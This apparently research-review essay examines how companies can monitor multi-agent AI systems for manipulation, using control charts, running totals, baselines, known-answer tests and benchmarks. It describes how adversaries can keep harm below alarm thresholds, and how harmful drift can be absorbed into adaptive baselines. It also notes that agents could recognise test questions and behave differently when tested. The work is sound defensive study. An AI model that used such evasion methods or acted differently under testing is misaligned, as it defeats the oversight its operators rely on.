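A useful measure of a monitor is therefore the most harm an attacker can do without raising an alarm. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, by Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, proposed this measure and compared monitors at the same level of false alarms. That level has to be fixed because a higher alarm threshold reduces false alarms but lets a hidden attacker do more without being detected, as *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor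 attacks* (2021) explains.

Most of the monitors that Urbina and colleagues reviewed judge each measurement separately. They found that monitors that also keep a running total of past deviations limit harm better. One such total is

$$S_{k+1} = \max(0,\; S_k + |r_k| - \delta),$$

where $r_k$ is the difference between the expected and observed value at step $k$, and $\delta$ is an allowance for normal variation. The monitor raises an alarm when $S$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. In a test at a water-treatment plant, the researchers interfered with a pump that controls acidity. Only the monitor with the running total detected it, although both monitors had the same probability of a false alarm.

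The same method could apply to a supplier's agent that exaggerates scarcity to raise prices. Suppose a company places 50 orders of $10,000 each and monitors how far each price deviates from an expected one. A monitor that checks each order separately and allows deviations of up to 10% could miss as much as $50,000 in overcharging. Another monitor might subtract a 2% allowance from each deviation, keep a running total of the results, and raise an alarm when the total exceeds 20 percentage points. It could miss at most 2 × 50 + 20 = 120 percentage points of one order, or $12,000. If both monitors raised the same number of false alarms, the second would be much better, even if neither ever caught the supplier.

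This protection depends on harm increasing with the size of the deviation. Urbina and colleagues point out that attacks on physical systems can cause anything from slight to severe damage, while attacks on information systems usually either succeed or fail. The false bank notice is of the second kind. It is most convincing when its wording is most ordinary, so the thief can make it look normal without weakening it, and one successful message can divert the whole payment.

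To measure the effect for agents, researchers could simulate a company and fix the number of false alarms it will accept, such as ten a day. Testers who know how the monitor works would try to cause the largest loss they can without raising an alarm, then repeat the test with no monitor. The difference between the two losses would be the monitor's benefit against careful attackers, which detection rates and AUC don't show. For example, BlindGuard's AUC against agents that imitate honest reasoning doesn't show whether those agents did less damage than cruder attackers. Researchers should report gradual losses, such as those from inflated prices, separately from all-or-nothing ones. If a monitor cut undetected overcharging from $50,000 to $12,000 but left losses from false bank notices unchanged, an average would hide the company's need for another defense against the false notices.

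## Telling legitimate change from manipulation

The running total that limits overcharging depends on an expected price, which the company has to revise when the market changes. Every baseline needs similar revision because of drift, the gradual or sudden change in what is normal. If the company never updates a baseline, honest changes will cause false alarms, but a baseline that it keeps updating may come to include manipulation.

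### Good reasons for messages to change

Replacing an agent's model can change how the agent writes. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 27,803 runs by agents based on 80 models. Newer models used fewer collaborative words such as "we", "please" and "thanks" (a correlation of −0.68 with release date) and were more likely to state a plan at each step (a correlation of 0.42). The study compared models from many developers, not one agent before and after an upgrade, but its results suggest that a baseline built from an agent's wording will go out of date as a company upgrades its models.

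Replacing an agent's model can also change its behavior, even if its memory and rules stay the same. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, gave three open-weight models the same role, memories and rules, and pressed them to break workplace policies. Gemma 4 broke the policy in 2.9% of runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 5.5% and GLM-5.3-Flash in 6.2%. A company that replaced Gemma with GLM would see about twice as many violations. The difference between Gemma and DeepSeek was barely statistically significant, and the difference between DeepSeek and GLM was not. All three models stated a strong commitment to the rules in every run, so asking them about their commitment would not have revealed any change.

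The company may not know that a model has changed. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent a one-letter request every hour to 189 services that offer language models over the internet. They compared the probabilities each model assigned to the first token of its answer. Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes, about 0.86 per service per year, so a company using ten services might expect about nine a year. The rate varied by provider, and none of the changes were at OpenAI. The method can't identify the cause of a change, so some may have been hardware or software changes with little effect on agents' messages. Two providers told the researchers they couldn't share details, and two others didn't reply.

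*AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) profiled 18 models on 23 aspects of how they work, such as when they ask the user questions. Telling a model to work differently changed some of these habits readily and others hardly at all. Instructions can change for bad reasons. Chauvin and colleagues cite three incidents in 2025 in which altered instructions reached users of the chatbot Grok on X. Its developers blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

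New tools and new descriptions of existing tools can also change how agents behave. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) reports that adding one sentence recommending a tool made two models use it more than seven times as often as an identical tool without that sentence. In *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026), rewriting a tool's description reduced agents' success about four times as much as adding or removing a tool. Yet the median number of tool calls barely moved across all the changes tested, so a metadata monitor might detect little.

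Agents also change as they talk to new partners and remember what they have read. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models the same questions before and after conversations or reading. After ten rounds of debate with another model, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its answers about moral dilemmas and safety. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers to political questions after long readings. Their actions also changed, in 40.6% and 23.3% of cases respectively. The debating partners were trying to persuade, but not to deceive or exploit. A monitor that compared behavior before and after would have found a large change whether or not the partners were manipulative.

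### Fixed and adaptive control charts

A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, is a simple way to monitor a number that varies over time. For agents, the number might be the average anomaly score of an hour's messages. The company takes a reference window of past values and computes their mean $\hat\mu$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma$. The chart raises an alarm when a new value falls outside the limits

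$$\hat\mu \pm k\hat\sigma.$$

If the mean is 50, the standard deviation is 2 and $k$ is 3, the limits are 44 and 56. When values follow a bell curve and the window contains 200 values, about 0.3% of normal values fall outside the limits. Hourly checks would then produce one false alarm roughly every two weeks.

A fixed chart keeps its original reference window. An adaptive chart always uses the most recent values, so its limits move with them.

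*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) compared legitimate change with manipulation in a simulation of five agents running on GPT-4o mini. The simulation used 50 questions, and the correct answers to ten of them changed over time. Each agent started with a fifth of the answers in its memory and learned the rest from the others. At every step, each agent picked another and asked it five questions.

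The monitor put the questions to every agent itself, without reading these exchanges, and turned the answers into embeddings. At each step, Helm and colleagues used the distances between embeddings to calculate a single number for the state of the whole group, and plotted it on the chart.

The fixed chart used limits calculated from steps 100 to 300. As the agents kept learning, the number drifted below the lower limit and the chart raised repeated alarms, although nobody was attacking the system. The adaptive chart, with a window of 200 steps, followed the drift and raised few alarms. Preventing the agents from learning would have been a poor solution, because when agents never replaced a stored answer, their accuracy on the changing questions fell to about 20%, no better than chance.

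An adaptive chart handles gradual learning better than sudden legitimate change. If a company upgrades all its agents overnight, the charted number may jump as sharply as it would in an attack, and the chart will raise an alarm in both cases.

### How long an alarm lasts

After a sudden, lasting change, an adaptive chart soon treats the new values as normal. Helm and colleagues prove that the chart's chance of raising an alarm returns to the ordinary false-alarm rate once its window contains only values from after the change. A chart with a 200-step window therefore has at most 200 steps to detect the change.

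It may have far fewer. New values raise the window's mean, and while the window contains both old and new values, they also increase its standard deviation. Suppose the number has averaged 50 with a standard deviation of 2, and it suddenly jumps to an average of 62. With $k = 3$, the upper limit then moves as follows:

| Steps since the jump | Mean of window | Standard deviation | Upper limit | Does a value of 62 raise an alarm? |
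|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 2.0 | 56.0 | Yes |
| 10 | 50.6 | 3.3 | 60.5 | Yes |
| 20 | 51.2 | 4.1 | 63.6 | No |
| 100 | 56.0 | 6.3 | 75.0 | No |
| 200 | 62.0 | 2.0 | 68.0 | No |

A typical new value stops raising alarms after about 15 steps. If the company checks hourly and the jump happens on Friday evening, the alarms will usually have stopped by Saturday afternoon. Staff who return on Monday should investigate the weekend's alarms even if no new ones are appearing. The company could also freeze the limits after an alarm until someone finds the cause.

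Harmful change that is gradual enough can be absorbed into an adaptive baseline in the same way, without raising noticeably more alarms than usual.

### Why adding up small deviations isn't enough

A running total, like the one for the supplier's prices, adds up deviations from an expected value, so the company still has to decide whether that value should be fixed or adaptive.

Suppose the supplier raises its price by 4%, and the monitor has the same 2% allowance and 20-point threshold as before. If the expected price is fixed, each order adds two points and the alarm goes off at the eleventh order, whether the supplier is exaggerating scarcity or passing on a real increase in costs.

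If the expected price is instead the average of the last ten orders, it rises along with the new price. The deviations shrink from 4 points to 3.6, then 3.2, and so on. The running total peaks at 6 and falls back to zero, so the monitor raises no alarm whether the increase is honest or not. The earlier limit of $12,000 on undetected overcharging therefore holds only if the company gets a correct expected price from another source, such as quotes from other suppliers.

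Helm and colleagues make the same argument about running totals in general. A total with an adaptive reference accumulates evidence of a change only while the change is entering the window, whereas one with a fixed reference also accumulates legitimate drift. They suggest that using an adaptive chart and a running total together might miss fewer harmful changes, but they did not test this.

### Proof and conjecture

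Helm and colleagues describe a trade-off between learning and security. A monitor should not raise extra alarms when agents learn from real changes in the world, but it should detect harmful drift. They prove that an adaptive chart can miss harmful drift. Under their assumptions, if there are enough harmful agents, some pattern of false answers can shift what the honest agents say, up to a certain amount, while keeping the alarm rate as close as one likes to its normal level.

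They also argue that a fixed chart fails to allow for learning, since a legitimate shift of more than $k$ standard deviations will cause false alarms. Their statement that the probability of an alarm approaches 1 is too strong for a single check. If the shift is only just over the limit and the values follow a bell curve, each check has about a 50% chance of raising an alarm. Repeated checks would still make an alarm almost certain before long. They also state in the theorem that a fixed chart detects harmful drift, but their proof doesn't address this claim. It could hold only for harm that moves the charted number, and a single false bank notice would hardly move it.

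The proofs assume that, when nothing is wrong, the values are independent and come from an unchanging distribution. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that this does not hold in practice or even in their own simulation, but they expect a weaker condition would be enough. They also assume, rather than derive, how strongly false answers affect the number on the chart.

Helm and colleagues conjecture more broadly that, under suitable conditions, no monitor of any kind can both allow for learning and detect every adversary. They also conjecture that for any particular adversary there is some monitor that would catch it.

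Their experiments have limits too. In the main simulations, all agents could talk to each other and used the same model and a simple memory. The harmful agents did not coordinate or respond to the monitor. Many of the repeated runs, including those with up to 100,000 agents, replaced the language model with a simple rule for looking up answers. The charts describe the whole group, so an alarm doesn't identify the agent responsible. The researchers also calculated each step's number using data from later steps, which a company monitoring live agents would not yet have.

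### Baselines that already contain manipulation

A fixed baseline can be wrong from the start if manipulation was already going on when the company recorded it. Suppose a fixed reference window has 200 values, 20 of which come from hours when manipulation raised the average from 50 to 62. The upper limit will be 63.6, as in the row for 20 steps in the table above, so the same manipulation will usually raise no alarm later. Those 20 values stay in the window until somebody replaces the baseline, whereas they would eventually leave the window of an adaptive chart.

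Statistics that give less weight to extreme values can help. If the company uses the median instead of the mean and estimates the spread from the middle half of the values, the upper limit in this example drops to about 57, so a value of 62 raises an alarm. But this works only while most of the reference data are clean and the manipulation looks unusual. If most agents are already cheating, the median will be typical of cheating agents.

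A baseline from a closed environment, like LumiMAS's, avoids most contamination but lacks the unexpected events of real work. The company could instead audit part of its live traffic by confirming account numbers and prices with suppliers, then use that part as a reference. Filtering out anomalies is not enough, because false messages that look ordinary would remain.

Contamination can also affect how a monitor measures change. Helm and colleagues note that a live version of their method would need a reference period to set the scale on which it compares later behavior. An adversary active during that period could distort the scale.

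### Versions and announcements

Many sudden changes have a known date and cause, so a company can replace the baseline when they happen. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes tying an agent's baseline to its model version. When the version changes, the baseline becomes invalid and software suspends the agent until it passes its tests again. The software also records a hash of the agent's instructions, a short code that changes whenever the text does. A new baseline for a high-risk agent requires at least 500 samples of its reasoning.

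Rebuilding baselines often creates opportunities for error. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulation of 17 agents, a threshold set by a common method flagged about 90% of the high-risk agents whose behavior had not changed, because calibration and monitoring used different sample sizes. The false alarms disappeared when the researchers calibrated the threshold with the same calculation the monitor used in operation.

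Version-tied baselines work well for upgrades that the company makes itself. They help much less with memory and learning, which change an agent's behavior between versions. They are also hard to apply to a supplier's agent, because the company usually can't see which model it runs on. A new version number is no evidence that the change was harmless.

Suppliers could announce their changes so that the monitor's operators know when to expect different messages. But Chauvin and colleagues found many apparent changes that providers had not disclosed. In a small manual test in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security test the next. The paper treats this as a sign of an unannounced change, but randomness in the model's output could also explain it.

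An announcement of a change is only a claim, so if a supplier's agent writes that its invoices will look different from Monday, the company should confirm this with a person at the supplier before it relaxes any alarm. Even a true announcement of new invoicing software explains only the new format and gives no reason to accept a new account number that arrives in the same week.

### Test questions with known answers

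A company can also give its agents a fixed set of test questions at regular intervals and compare the answers with earlier ones. The monitor in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) records a model's behavior once and checks for differences every few hours. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a cheaper method, tried on 131 model services. It uses questions on which a model is nearly undecided, so that a tiny change in the model visibly changes its answers. Both methods help detect unannounced updates, but they compare against a fixed baseline, so they react to improvements as well as to harm.

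*RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on both a permanent set of questions and a fresh one. It measures the share of requests on which the old version $g_t$ and the new version $g_{t+1}$ reach different outcomes, such as answering, refusing or asking a person:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr\big[g_t(x) \ne g_{t+1}(x)\big].$$

If an update changes the outcome for 10 of 500 test messages, $D$ is 2%, and an employee can read all ten. The tests also need correct answers to compare with, because a changed outcome may be correct, and $D$ does not count errors that leave the outcome unchanged, such as approving the same payment to a different account.

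An average score can hide important changes. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that updates could raise average accuracy and still cause errors on questions the old model had answered correctly, and that no single signal reliably predicted which questions these would be. Model judges have the same problem. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compared versions of models that judge search results and found that many individual verdicts changed in all six model families. A company that upgrades its judge should therefore retest it too.

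Checking agents' answers against known correct ones has a major advantage over using a learned baseline, because it compares agents with the truth rather than with their past behavior. An agent can keep learning without being flagged, as long as it still answers correctly. In the simulation by Helm and colleagues, the honest agents became less accurate when another agent started giving false answers, so a monitor with the correct answers could have detected the harm directly. But someone would have had to keep the answers to the ten changing questions up to date from a reliable source.

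The choice of questions can also help identify the cause of a change. Bridgeford and Helm (2025), in *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated 99 members of the US Congress with agents that drew on each member's Twitter posts. The underlying model stayed the same while the posts accumulated. Around the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, the agents' answers about public health shifted much more clearly than their answers about politics in general, and answers to control questions about candy showed no such pattern. A company could ask its agents about both payments and delivery routes. A new model would probably change both sets of answers, while false information about one supplier's account, or a true notice that the supplier had changed banks, should change only the answers about that account.

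Test questions cover only what somebody thought to ask, and a company can use them only on agents it can query. An agent can also answer every test correctly and then send a false message, especially if it can recognize the tests. Chauvin and colleagues raise a similar concern about model providers, which could identify monitoring requests and give consistent answers only to those.

### Outside checks and the trade-off

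Phoning the supplier to confirm a new account requires no baseline, so drift doesn't affect it. A new model may reword the notice completely without changing who owns the account. The company can also check some other claims without a baseline, such as whether a delivery arrived, by looking at its records. But it has no records for checking many claims, such as a supplier's prediction of a shortage.

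Whether any of these remedies escapes the trade-off depends on what it adds to the monitor's information. Let $P$ be the probability distribution of everything the monitor observes during a legitimate change, and $Q$ the distribution during a harmful one. The total variation distance between them, $d(P,Q)$, is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ assign to the same event. Raising an alarm is one such event, so the detection rate $D$ and the false-alarm rate $F$ must satisfy

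$$D - F \le d(P,Q).$$

The total variation distance between legitimate and harmful changes, measured on the data the monitor sees, limits how well it can tell them apart. If the distance is 0.05, a monitor that flags 1% of legitimate changes can detect at most 6% of harmful ones, whichever statistic it uses. If a true notice of new bank details and a false one are identical, the distance is zero as long as the monitor sees only the message and its metadata. Suppose the company also phones the supplier, who denies the change in 95% of false cases and 1% of true ones. With that answer included in the data, the distance is at least 0.94.

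An outside check therefore seems to avoid the trade-off for claims like this, if the adversary can't influence the answer. Version-tied baselines and announcements avoid it only if they give the monitor reliable information about why behavior changed. Known-answer tests provide that information for the subjects they cover, as long as agents behave the same way in tests as at work. The conjecture by Helm and colleagues is most plausible for monitors that see only the agents' behavior, because an adversary may be able to make harmful behavior look like learning. They expect monitors with access to activations or tool calls to face the same trade-off, but call this an open question.

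A proof could settle the theoretical question of whether an adversary can always bring $d(P,Q)$ close to zero while still causing a given amount of harm. The proof would need exact assumptions about what the monitor observes and what the adversary can't alter.

To test whether a remedy escapes the trade-off, researchers could build pairs of equally large and equally fast changes, one legitimate and one malicious. For example, agents might learn a supplier's real new prices or false ones, or receive a good model update or a sabotaged one. The researchers would allow each remedy the same number of false alarms on the legitimate changes and give the adversary full knowledge of the monitor. They would run the test with both clean and contaminated reference data, making the changes more gradual each round. If a remedy's detection rate fell toward its false-alarm rate as the changes became more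 gradual, it would not have escaped the trade-off. If the detection rate stayed high, the researchers would still need to measure how many legitimate changes the remedy had delayed, and for how long.

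## What published test scores show

Researchers usually test a monitor on a benchmark, a fixed collection of harmless and harmful examples, and publish its AUC, F1 or detection rate. A company can rely on that score only if its own harmless messages would set off false alarms about as often as the benchmark's, and if the monitor detected the harmful examples by features that real attacks share. The first large benchmark for intrusion detection met neither condition.

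### The DARPA evaluations

In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory compared intrusion detectors for DARPA, the US military's research agency. To protect privacy, the laboratory generated artificial traffic for an imaginary Air Force base and added attacks. *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data* (Mahoney and Chan, 2003) describes the second round. Eight organizations entered 18 systems, which had to find 201 attacks in two weeks of traffic with no more than ten false alarms a day. The best four caught between 40% and 55% of the attacks they were designed to detect.

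In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), McHugh objected that nobody had shown the artificial traffic would cause as many false alarms as real traffic. The laboratory said its traffic resembled what it had recorded at real bases, but published few of the statistics behind this claim. Real networks also carry a lot of odd but harmless data. For example, badly written software can send bursts of packets that look exactly like a deliberate flood. McHugh found no sign that the laboratory had included such data.

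The test data also had too little traffic. On four days that McHugh checked, traffic averaged between 9 and 51 kilobits per second, although the base supposedly had hundreds of workstations. A single building at Portland State University, with about 100 workstations, averaged 500 kilobits per second. The laboratory reported false alarms per day, which increase with traffic. A detector with ten false alarms a day at 50 kilobits per second would have about 100 a day in that building at the same error rate per packet. DARPA's goal was a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, but McHugh pointed out that DARPA still had to specify what the 0.1% was a percentage of.

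McHugh nevertheless called the evaluation the only large-scale attempt at an objective comparison. It found that the research systems were very poor at detecting new attacks, and this finding hardly depended on the artificial traffic. A simulation can therefore reveal attacks that a monitor misses, even if it can't predict how many false alarms the monitor will raise in real use.

Mahoney and Chan found that the simulation could also make a useless detector look good. They built one that "could not possibly work". It examined a single byte of each packet that opened a connection and raised an alarm if that byte had a value absent from training. Using the third byte of the sender's address, it caught 79 of 177 attacks, or 45%, with 43 false alarms. That would have put it among the best systems in the competition.

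The detector succeeded because the simulated training traffic came from only 29 outside addresses, so new senders stood out. Mahoney and Chan also recorded traffic from a real university server, which had received connections from 24,924 addresses. When they mixed this traffic into the benchmark, the same detector caught no attacks and raised no alarms, presumably because the training data now contained every possible value of the byte.

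Simulated conversations between agents could contain similar shortcuts. If a benchmark has a few dozen honest senders and every attacker is a newcomer, a check that flags new senders will score very well. At a company that gains customers every day, the same check would constantly raise false alarms.

### Newer datasets and unseen attacks

Researchers kept using the DARPA traffic for years, partly through KDD Cup '99, a dataset derived from the 1998 recordings, according to KDnuggets (2007). Later benchmarks also had errors. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) reports that users of two popular collections from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity found duplicated packets, wrongly assembled connections, inconsistent timestamps and mistaken labels. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* cites an analysis of seven popular benchmarks that identified six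 recurring design flaws, including too little variety and unclear labels. These flaws correlated strongly with poor performance in real networks.

Flood (2025), in *Enhancing Trust in NIDS*, measured how complex the benchmarks for network intrusion detection systems (NIDS) are and found them much simpler than even basic benchmarks in other fields. Flood also observes that researchers often justify using machine learning by its ability to recognize new attacks but rarely measure that ability.

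Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, measured how well detectors catch unseen families of attack, using a corrected version of the widely used CIC-IDS2017 benchmark. Four detectors learned from harmless traffic and five families of attack, such as port scans and password guessing, and then had to detect a sixth. Zaro repeated the test with each of the six families as the unseen one. Two more detectors learned only from harmless traffic, as a baseline does. All six detectors had thresholds set for a false-alarm rate of 1%.

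| Detector | Training data | Unseen attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Harmless traffic and other attacks | 76% |
| XGBoost | Harmless traffic and other attacks | 40% |
| Convolutional network | Harmless traffic and other attacks | 26% |
| Transformer | Harmless traffic and other attacks | 23% |
| Isolation forest | Harmless traffic only | 10.5% |
| Autoencoder | Harmless traffic only | 4.6% |

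The first four caught at least 99.9% of attacks from families they had trained on, so an ordinary benchmark score would not have shown how badly most of them did on new families.

AUC alone would not have shown how weak the isolation forest and the autoencoder were. Their AUCs were 0.88 and 0.90, which sound respectable. Most attacks looked more unusual than most harmless traffic, but few looked more unusual than 99% of it, because harmless traffic includes many oddities. On one family of attacks, floods from many computers at once, the isolation forest caught essentially nothing despite an AUC of 0.88.

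These results count against the argument that a baseline is the best defense against new attacks. In the BlindGuard tests, the detector trained on labeled attacks did worse than the baseline when the type of attack changed, but in Zaro's tests, all four detectors trained on labeled attacks did better than both baselines. The difference may be that Zaro trained on five families of attacks, while the labeled detector in the BlindGuard tests was trained on only one type. Examples of known attacks may help against new ones if they are varied enough. Network connections are very different from agents' messages, so somebody would need to test this with agents.

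Scores also depended heavily on the random sample used. Zaro ran each test five times with different samples. The random forest caught more than 80% of unseen port scans in two of the runs and about 25% in the other three. A paper that reported only one run could have given either figure.

### A study of failing agents

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, looked for similar shortcuts in agent tests. They studied silent failures, in which an agent leaves a task unfinished without an error message, rather than manipulation. But their main detector is a learned baseline like those other researchers propose for detecting manipulation, so both could have the same problems.

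The agent in the main test ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and served simulated airline and retail customers. A run counted as a success if the database ended up in the correct state. Only 64 of the 660 runs succeeded, and the baseline came from those. At each step $t$, the detector compares the agent's activations $h_t$ with their mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in successful runs:

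$$z_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \left\lVert \frac{h_t - \mu}{\sigma} \right\rVert$$

Here $d$ is the number of activations. If every activation is two standard deviations from its mean, $z_t$ is 2. A run's anomaly score is its highest $z_t$. When scoring a successful run, Naagarajan and Streif left it out of the baseline so that its own activations could not make it look normal.

The paper compares this detector with several others, including two that count only how much the agent writes or how many steps it takes.

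| What the detector uses | AUC |
|---|---|
| Verdict of a model judge | 0.43 |
| Text embeddings | 0.55 |
| Unfamiliar sequences of tool calls | 0.62 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.64 |
| Number of steps | 0.72 |
| Activations | 0.79 |

The text detector measures the cosine distance from the average embedding of successful runs, so it is essentially the simple monitor for content. It did worse than measuring transcript length. The detector for tool calls follows the general idea of SentinelAgent but omits its language models. The judge, a mid-sized open-weight model, classified 99% of the runs as failures, which is little evidence of how a stronger judge would do.

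Activations did best, but part of their success also came from transcript length. When Naagarajan and Streif removed the statistical effect of length, the AUC for activations fell to 0.68. Length isn't a reliable sign of failure, because failing runs were longer than successful ones in the airline tasks but slightly shorter in the retail tasks. A monitor that learned to rely on length could therefore fail when an agent is given a different kind of task.

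The text detector's score also depended on the model that played the customer. In a separate comparison, Naagarajan and Streif replaced GPT-4o with Qwen2.5 32B as the customer and kept the agent's settings the same. The AUC for text fell from 0.81 to 0.55, while the AUC for activations rose slightly, from 0.78 to 0.81. These sets contained only 21 and 13 successful runs, so the figures are rough, but the text detector also scored 0.55 on the 660 runs, where Qwen again played the customer. A company can't see which models its suppliers' agents use, and a text monitor that worked well with one supplier might do little better than guessing with another.

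Text embeddings were also more sensitive than activations to a contaminated baseline. When 30% of the runs treated as successful had actually failed, the AUC for text dropped from 0.86 to 0.75, but the AUC for activations barely changed. Naagarajan and Streif explain that most steps in a failed run are normal, so failed runs hardly affect the activation baseline, which is calculated from individual steps. The text baseline averages one vector per run, so the distinctive wording of a failure enters the average directly.

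They also tested a stale baseline by changing a setting that makes the agent's word choice more random and keeping the old baseline. The AUC fell from 0.818 to 0.793, and a new baseline brought it back to 0.814. The small loss is encouraging, but the change was mild because the model, tools and tasks stayed the same. AUC also can't show whether the old alarm threshold still worked. If every run's score had risen by the same amount, the AUC would have been unchanged, but the monitor could have flagged far more good runs.

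Precision was the main weakness. A detector that combined activations, text and tool errors caught 63% of failures at a false-alarm rate of 10%. In the test collection, 98% of its alarms were right, but only because 87% of the runs had failed. Naagarajan and Streif calculate that precision would be 25% if 5% of runs failed and 6% if 1% did. They conclude that such a monitor should rank runs for people to review. If failures were as rare as manipulation in the company's messages, about 0.002%, precision would be about 0.01%.

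### Checking tests of agent monitors

Tests of monitors that look for manipulation have some of the same problems. In the main tests of BlindGuard and XG-Guard, the monitors always flagged three agents, the number that were compromised. Under this rule, every missed attacker causes exactly one false alarm. The results therefore give no false-alarm rate for a system that isn't under attack. On such a system, the same rule would always flag three honest agents.

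A company needs to know how often the alarm would go off when nothing is wrong. LumiMAS measured this by scoring harmless runs separately, and found a 65% false-alarm rate in one application.

A monitor that never trains on attacks can still benefit from them if its builders use attack results to choose its settings. LumiMAS and AcMAS both used attack examples to set alarm thresholds. A stricter test would fix every setting before anyone ran the attacks. It would also cover several unfamiliar types of attack, as Zaro's did, because a single change of attack can favor either kind of detector.

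None of the rival detectors in BlindGuard's main comparison ignored message content, though rules that do are easy to test. Compromised agents in such tests follow different instructions from honest ones, so their answers may also differ in length. If ranking the agents by answer length gave an AUC close to BlindGuard's, most of BlindGuard's apparent accuracy could come from this difference. Researchers with the original logs could test this ranking in minutes.

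In the LumiMAS tests, the metadata detector did about as well as the combined detector on runs attacked through a web page, so this attack was about as easy to detect without reading any text.

Similar shortcuts can inflate a monitor's apparent ability to find where a run went wrong. On three sets of runs in Naagarajan and Streif's study, a rule that always picked the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. Most of these agents had given up, and the labels marked giving up as the decisive step. In a larger set, only 11% of failures had a step that demonstrably made success impossible. A monitor meant to identify the first manipulative message should therefore have to beat a rule that always picks the same position in the conversation.

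### How much clean traffic a proof takes

Few tests include enough harmless examples to show that false alarms are rare. If a monitor has a false-alarm rate of $f$, the chance that it raises no false alarm in $n$ independent harmless messages is $(1-f)^n$. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

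| Harmless items with no false alarm | 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 64 | 4.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

The first row gives the number of successful runs in the main test by Naagarajan and Streif. Even a monitor that flagged none of them could have a false-alarm rate of 4.6%. To show that a monitor meets Axelsson's requirement of 1 in 100,000, a company would need to test it on about 300,000 harmless messages without a false alarm. With one false alarm, it would need about 474,000 messages, and with three, about 775,000.

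A monitor that only just meets the requirement will usually fail this test. With a true false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, it would raise an average of three false alarms in 300,000 messages and have only a 5% chance of raising none. A monitor with a rate of 1 in 1,000,000 would have a 74% chance of passing.

The company in the example exchanges 300,000 messages in about seven hours, and it would have to investigate only the alarms. The harder condition to meet is independence. Messages in the same conversation share a subject, a sender and often a format, so one odd conversation can set off many alarms. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by approximately

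$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of messages per conversation and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. With 50 messages per conversation and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 5.9. The 300,000 messages are then worth only about 51,000 independent ones, enough to show a rate below roughly 1 in 17,000. Seven hours of traffic would also miss the end-of-month invoices and the next software upgrade, so the test should run for weeks.

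### A trial that could decide

A field trial at such a company could test the claims made for learned baselines and other monitors. It would compare three baselines, built from text, metadata and the activations of the company's own agents, with four other monitors: a set of written rules, a current model used as a judge, a classifier trained on labeled attacks, and a content-blind rule based on message length and whether the sender is new.

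In the first month, each monitor's builders would train it and set its threshold to allow ten false alarms a day, or 1 in 100,000 messages. They would then freeze the settings or commit to a fixed procedure for updating them. The test itself would last 60 days and include at least one planned model upgrade and one supplier's switch to new invoicing software.

During those 60 days, an independent team would plant 400 manipulative messages, about seven a day, using test accounts so that no money could be lost. The team would send 100 of each of four kinds: false statements in ordinary wording, hidden instructions, threats and other pressure, and requests sent by unusual routes. The builders would have seen examples of only two of these kinds beforehand.

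The team would also plant 400 harmless messages, each matched to a manipulative one. A false bank notice, for example, would be paired with a true one that had the same wording and type of sender. This would guard against the problem that Mahoney and Chan found in the DARPA data, where attacks stood out because of how the laboratory had produced them. If a monitor flagged the planted harmless messages much more often than ordinary traffic, it would be detecting the planting rather than the manipulation. A short pilot could catch such flaws before the trial. McHugh criticized the DARPA evaluation for apparently not having one.

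Human reviewers would investigate every alarm without knowing which monitor raised it. If all seven monitors stayed within their limits, there would be about 70 false alarms a day, few enough for one or two people to review. The company would record results overall, by kind of attack and by week. It would also have reviewers explain the misses and false alarms. McHugh considered such explanations more useful for improving detectors than a single score.

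If Denning's hypothesis holds for agents, the baselines should catch many messages of the two unfamiliar kinds, including some that the rules, the judge and the classifier miss. If the critics from intrusion detection are right, the baselines should raise more than ten false alarms per day after the upgrade, or catch little that the content-blind rule misses. Those who prefer rules or judges would expect their preferred method to catch more than the baselines with the same number of false alarms. A rule that requires a phone call should work against the false bank notices, but every text monitor should fail because each false notice has the same wording as a genuine one.

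The most useful figure for a company would be the number of attacks that only a baseline caught. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, a baseline would flag about 0.004 of the 400 planted messages by chance, so even five such catches would be real detections. Whether five are worth ten false alarms a day would depend on the losses they prevented. If adding a baseline to the rules and the judge raised the number of attacks caught from 200 to 260, most companies would probably want one. If a baseline caught none of the 100 ordinary-looking false statements, the company could be 95% confident that it catches fewer than 3% of them.

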